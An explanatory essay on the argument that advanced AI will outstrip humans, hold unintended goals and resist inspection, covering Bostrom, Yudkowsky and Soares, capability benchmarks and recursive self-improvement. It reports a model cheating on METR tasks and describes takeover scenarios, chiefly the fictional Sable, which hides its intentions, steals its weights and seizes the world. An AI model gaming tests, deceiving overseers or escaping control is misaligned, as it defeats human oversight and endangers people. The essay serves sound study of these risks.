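# The argument that advanced AI will be smarter than humans, have unrelated values and be impossible to inspect

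## What the argument claims and where it came from

Many people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe base their case on three claims: AI systems will surpass human ability in nearly every field, their goals may have nothing to do with human goals, and nobody can look inside them to check what those goals are. If all three are true, people could build something more capable than themselves and discover too late to stop it that it was pursuing goals they never intended.

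Researchers usually call that outcome "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the 2025 edition's distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the results. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that get around human oversight or oppose it. The argument from ability, values and opacity is about the active kind, while the passive kind can happen even if AI systems have no strange goals.

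The evidence so far concerns individual abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and it does not show that current systems could bring about a full loss of control. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By August, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), there was evidence of systems using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

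### From Good to Bostrom

The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The passage that later writers quote most comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had been a wartime codebreaker with Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever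 make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers often cut that condition when they quote the passage. The cut changes the meaning considerably, because Good thought the machine would have to tell people how to control it. He nevertheless opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that the word "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines taking over. Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy of the note.

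Good's passage supports the claim about ability but contains almost nothing about what the machine would be trying to do. He was partly optimistic about understanding how it worked. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought a theory of how groups of neurons work together would make its behaviour "partly explicable". He declined to guess about the later machines, which other machines would design.

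In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even one as odd as counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful for achieving them, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged, which is how even a goal that looks silly could become dangerous.

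Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known form. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, boil the standard argument down to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of the human species. (They deny that it follows.)

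Those premises don't include opacity. In 2012, Bostrom mentioned that a superintelligence might be opaque to human analysis in certain respects, but he thought people could still predict a fair amount about it. If its designers were competent, it would pursue the goal they gave it. If engineers had copied it from a human brain, it might inherit human motives. Whatever its final goal, it would probably pursue the instrumental goals that serve nearly any final goal.

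### How a language model is made

The claim that advanced AI will be impossible to inspect is prominent today because of how companies now build AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Understanding the phrase requires some idea of how a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is made.

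A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. The network turns text into numbers, passes them from layer to layer, and ends with a probability for each word that might come next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they differ with every input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next and determine how the model behaves.

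Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the right answer more probable, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. This repeats billions of times. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world, but developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant.

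In post-training, developers may train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The reward is a signal for adjusting the model's weights, and the finished model may or may not care about whatever earned it. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

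The last step turns the model into an agent. Developers add software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The model can then work through a task in a loop, in which it plans, acts, receives the result and decides what to do next, with much less human oversight than a chatbot has. The arguments about loss of control are mostly about agents, since a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to act on whatever goals it has.

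People choose the data, rewards and tests throughout this process, but they do not write the weights, and a finished model has no line of code where a programmer could look up its goals. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that engineers can read traditional software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour.

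### The argument in its 2025 form

Yudkowsky and Soares build their case around this picture of training, and it has more steps than the older version, which had two premises. They argue that someone will eventually build superintelligence, since companies are openly trying to, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. They also argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks trains it to want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that an AI wants an outcome in this sense if it reliably steers towards it and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program that defends its queen and sets traps therefore wants to win.

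The argument depends most on their next claim, that developers will not get the wants they train for. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and thereby produced people who like sweetness. Those people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Training for helpful behaviour might likewise produce a system with an inner preference that leads it to be helpful during training but not once it has more options. Such a system would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. It could cause harm without malice, just as people destroy the habitat of orangutans because they have other uses for the land.

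Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, and they spend three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Their thesis is conditional but unhedged. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, accepts the thesis but would say that everyone "probably" dies. Kraus accepts less of it, and thinks the book leaves open how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people would do in the years before it existed.

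### What "orthogonal" does and does not mean

Bostrom took the word "orthogonal" from geometry. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. This doesn't tell us which agents will exist, just as knowing that almost any latitude and longitude mark a place on the globe doesn't tell us where the cities are.

The orthogonality thesis is thus only that a certain kind of AI system could exist. The danger depends on whether the systems people actually build are likely to be of that kind. Bostrom's graph has a point for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as for one devoted to paperclips, so "orthogonal" does not mean that an AI's values will be opposed or unrelated to human ones.

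The thesis's main defenders agree. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *Orthogonality* page of their supplement that it has no bearing on how easy or hard any particular goal is to instil. Tarsney (2025) is similarly careful in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, writing that great intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals.

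Bostrom also makes a claim about which values an AI is likely to have, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the only preferences training makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both of these very different forecasts but doesn't support either.

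Popular discussion mixes the two kinds of claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, describes a slide from the claim that a very intelligent AI could have almost any motives, to the claim that there is a substantial chance its motives will be unfriendly, and then to the claim that intelligence and motives are so independent that misalignment is almost certain. One of its examples is a paper by Denkenberger and colleagues, which calls the goals of an intelligence "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. Another is the philosopher William MacAskill's description of the scenario associated with *Superintelligence*, in which the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. The essay also reports two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely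 weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how common the mistake is.

In a third example, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible goals without a specific reason to think so. His question is persuasive if building an AI is like picking a goal at random, which is the missing premise. But developers do not pick at random. They train on human writing, reward the conduct they like and discard models that behave badly. That may not be enough, but whether it is depends on how training works, and the size of the space cannot settle it.

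Critics also confuse the possibility claim with the likelihood claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate, whereas the two developed together in evolved creatures. If artificial systems resemble evolved creatures in this respect, there is reason to doubt the likelihood claim. This doesn't refute the possibility claim, which is about which agents could exist, however they come about.

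### What supporters would have to show

In *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, AI Impacts calls the strength of the case "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". It depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from human ones, how much smarter it is than everyone else, and how easily it could do damage.

To establish the claim about ability, supporters would have to show that AI will outdo people at the things on which control depends, such as long-range planning, research, persuasion and acting in the world over long periods, and that progress will continue well past the human level. High exam scores are not enough to show this. AI Impacts points out that the fair comparison is with people who have the latest technology to help them. An AI that can outwit an unaided person might still lose to an organisation with good AI tools of its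 own.

The possibility claim about values rebuts the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system is bound to be good. The rest of the argument about values depends on the likelihood claim. Evidence for that claim would have to come from an account of which goals training tends to produce, or from experiments on trained models. It would have to show goals that persist across situations and differ from the intended ones in ways that matter, since a bad answer alone shows only an error.

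The claim about opacity has a modest and a strong version. The modest one is that nobody can fully explain a large model's behaviour from its weights and activations. The strong one is that nobody can detect a dangerous goal by any available means, whether by studying activations, reading the chain of thought or testing the model's behaviour. The argument for catastrophe depends on something close to the strong version still being true when dangerous systems arrive. Opacity is not in itself evidence of bad goals. A model that nobody understands might be harmless, but its developers would have a hard time proving it.

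## What "smarter than humans" means and how current systems compare

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to outdo any one person, however clever, which is easier than outdoing people who work together. Many people who talk about AI "smarter than humans" mean something weaker still. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. His definition is far weaker than Bostrom's and leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

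### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a computer copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original and could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing system across many general domains. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of it, and they do best on problems that people can split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, in the way that people think better than chimpanzees, who could not prove a theorem however many of them there were or however long they had.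 Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two.

Current systems have some of the speed and numbers of a superintelligence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each working on part of a job. But a fast system is a speed superintelligence only if it can do everything a human mind can, and a thousand agents with the same weakness may not make up for it.

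### Legg and Hutter's measure

These definitions rely on an informal sense of what good performance is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to make it exact. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

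- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It can be anything a computer could simulate that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a market.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1, so that no single environment can swamp the others.
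- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π), the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights can change how two agents compare. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other, and agent B earns the reverse. With equal weights they would tie. Under the formula, A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and B scores about 0.053, so A counts as more than twice as intelligent.

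Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To know K(μ), one would have to show that no program shorter than the best one found simulates the environment. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. There are also infinitely many environments, and the rewards may stretch over an unlimited future. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that an approximation can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close it is. They built a prototype that tests simple learning programs on a random sample of environments, but it is far from being able to compare a mathematician with a chatbot.

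The weighting is also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is a strong one here, because an agent could score highly in very simple environments and do badly in human society, which is complicated. K(μ) also depends on the programming language, so a different language can change which of two agents scores higher.

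The formula is still useful because it shows that scoring intelligence with a single number requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. People who design practical tests make the same choices but usually say much less about them.

### The Riemann hypothesis and FrontierMath

AI systems have gone furthest beyond people in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a precise prediction about how the prime numbers are distributed, and generations of leading mathematicians failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

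He posted 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative had checked the proof and declared "full confidence" in it, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Expert review of a conventional paper on such a problem could have taken years. The check doesn't require understanding the idea behind a proof, because the software only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

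The proof is correct but very hard for people to read. An AI-written version in ordinary language that Alpöge tried ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty". He is still working to understand the mathematics the proof uses.

Claude's share of the credit is less clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quotes a four-page note in which Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So an expert and an AI together did what no person had done alone, but this doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof if given only the statement of the problem.

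Alpöge's proof followed other AI successes in mathematics. TechSpot reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of liquids and gases, in September 2026. In October, less than two months before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI released hundreds of major proofs, including a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao called that result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might settle the full hypothesis by 2050.

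FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks steady progress better than famous problems do, since each of those can be solved for the first time only once. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of unpublished, research-level math problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may run code and search the web, since they won't find the problems in published papers. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in early 2026. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

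OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of those 48 problems, which raises the suspicion that its models had been exposed to the answers. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of this. The model solved 55% of the problems Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see, though the samples are too small for the difference to mean much.

### Paid work

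Unlike FrontierMath problems, freelance projects are seldom completely specified and seldom have a definite answer. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents do this kind of work. It gives them real projects that clients paid people to do, and it counts how often evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

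That is an enormous improvement in 13 months, but the best model still did worse than the professional on nearly three in five projects. The professional on each project was one competent freelancer, which is a much lower standard than the best person in the field.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models, none of the six met its standard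 for an employee.

Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI systems are. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new AI models from old ones, without reference to human performance. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. All of these would make a system look more superhuman on benchmarks than it is.

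### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For most tasks, METR hires software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results to find the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

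The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, so success on two-hour tasks doesn't mean that the agent can do any two hours of anybody's job. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours.

By 2026 the test had few tasks long enough to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depended on how METR treated cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours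 if METR counted its cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

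Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal does report some progress on designing evaluations, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

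The trend in METR's data is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the older analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

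Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the internal figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks leave out most of the background knowledge that real work needs, and the extrapolated horizons are estimates derived from other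 benchmarks, not METR measurements. Even so, a system that can finish a week-long programming task half the time may be unreliable at much shorter jobs in an office.

### Uneven ability and the idea of a single scale

Researchers call this profile "jagged". The same system is superhuman at some tasks, ordinary at others and poor at a few, and its abilities don't group together the way a person's do. A mathematician who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably also judge whether a research plan was any good, but in an AI the first ability is only weak evidence of the second.

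Reliability is uneven too. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Mollick thinks the jaggedness of the newest models is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple mistakes and invented facts.

One likely cause is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as with choosing a research direction.

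Small changes to a test can also shift scores a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. The score falls to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian company's blog. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI reports 99.9%, while noze cites an outside measurement of 63%.

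Epoch AI nevertheless combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes sense because scores on different tests tend to rise together, but a single number hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and in mathematics, with a record 170, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The table below shows more such reversals, using figures that Anthropic published for its own and its competitors' models.

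| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research by agents (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

Fable 5.2 beats the other two on all four tests, so it ranks first under any weighting. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each beat the other on two tests, so which of them is "smarter" depends on the weights, as in the example with agents A and B. Likewise, current AI systems do better than people on many checkable problems and worse on much of the rest, so we can't say which is smarter without deciding which tasks matter.

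The tasks that matter for the argument about losing control are the ones on which control depends. How to weight different tasks would matter little for a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it would outperform humans under almost any weighting.

### Sable and the real proof

The Riemann hypothesis also appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in the story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. Sable's developer, a company called Galvanic, gives it a large set of mathematics problems, and it can solve the hypothesis. No real AI had done so when the book came out in September 2025.

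The real proof makes that part of the story seem much more plausible. Anyone who dismissed Sable because they thought no AI would soon do mathematics at that level was proved wrong in 14 months.

The proof gives much less support to what happens next in the story. Sable is dangerous because it is misaligned and is good enough at deception, planning and acting in the world to get what it wants. A proof demonstrates none of those abilities. Sable also differs from the models of its day. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video version of the story, says that it reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of in words, among other differences. Claude, by contrast, worked with a mathematician to produce a file that other people could check.

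This checking makes mathematics a special case. People can accept the theorem without trusting Claude, or even understanding its argument, because Lean catches any invalid step. There is no equivalent check for a business strategy or a plan for a safety experiment, so a misaligned system would have more room to mislead people in that kind of work.

The proof is also not strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. TechSpot's account describes nothing like an escape attempt, but in their scenario Sable hides its intentions from Galvanic, so a model could deliver a proof without incident whether or not it had hidden goals. Finding out whether real models have such goals takes experiments designed to detect them.

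An older thought experiment has held up less well as a literal prediction. In the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The idea possibly goes back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, according to the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*. Claude's success required nothing like this. But the thought experiment was about a system that pursues one goal without limit, and Claude's success does not tell us whether anyone could build such a system.

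### Better than any human, or better than humanity

The evidence supports the claim that current systems can be better than any human at particular tasks, but not that they are better than humanity at nearly everything. The Riemann hypothesis supports a slightly stronger claim than the first, since the whole mathematical profession had failed to settle it for 167 years. But the successful effort included a mathematician, and the proof drew on what Alpöge called "an astounding amount of mathematics", much of it developed by earlier mathematicians.

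Current systems do not meet the standard in the second claim, or several weaker ones. Mollick's definition of AGI requires only that an AI match most experts at most computer tasks, and he says the best model of November 2026 "almost" does. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent with a single freelancer, and the agent usually does worse. Neither test compares an AI with a large organisation that has its own AI tools.

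Weak results on judgment should not be too reassuring, though. METR has only a few such tasks, people must score them by hand, and the results are little help in predicting how quickly models will improve. A system could become better than people at planning or persuasion some time before anyone had a test good enough to show it.

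## Whether AI will go far beyond human ability

There is no known reason why ability should stop at the human level. The human brain is limited to what fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and chess programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion. People disagree about whether AI will get far beyond humans in nearly every field, and how soon. Those who expect it soon mostly rely on a version of Good's 1965 argument that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement.

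### The feedback loop

In the modern version, a company gives its AI agents part of the work of building the next model, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. This research leads to better training methods and so to a better model, which the company then uses to help build the one after it. At first people do most of the work, and their speed limits the process. Agents gradually take over more kinds of task until, in the full version, they do everything.

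Two effects then pull in opposite directions. Each new model gets more research done per month, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more research than the last. A simple growth model shows when each effect wins. Suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips, so that progress can come only from better software:

A = R^r

dR/dt = A, and therefore dR/dt = R^r

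- R is the total amount of research to date.
- A is the amount of research the AI workforce does per month, which is also the rate at which R grows (dR/dt).
- r is the returns parameter. Whenever R doubles, A grows by a factor of 2^r.

Each doubling of R takes twice as much new research as the one before, but the workforce does 2^r times as much research per month, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The doublings slow down if r is below 1 and speed up if r is above 1. The table shows one case of each, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

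| | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of R | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 4.2 months |
| Total time | 87 months | 31 months |
| Growth in A over that time | 4 times | 64 times |

With r at 1.5, the formula gives an infinite amount of research after about 41 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as the software approached the limits of the chips, and the size of the explosion depends on how far away those limits are. With r at 0.5, there is no explosion, but growth never stops, and real companies also keep buying chips. A low r would make a sudden jump to superintelligence unlikely, but AI could still get there more slowly.

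Nobody knows the real value of r. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that it would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over AI research, with a central estimate of 1.2. Both cases in the table fall within that range.

### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), before June the company's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its human researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. High-level planning was only a tiny part of their output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

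In November OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

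Besides completing assigned tasks, researchers have to choose problems, decide which experiments are worth running and work out what the results mean, a skill they call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret results on eight AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Every model was paired with the same coding agent, which kept a model's programming skill from affecting its score. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

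Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' results, has improved at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. The problems were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much research.

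Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between humans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same fields later published, and the AI proposals fell well short. The models were fairly good at finding the general directions a field would take but much weaker at turning them into concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so a model with better judgment than people would also lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

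### Whether research has sped up

None of these measurements shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out, using internal data and interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

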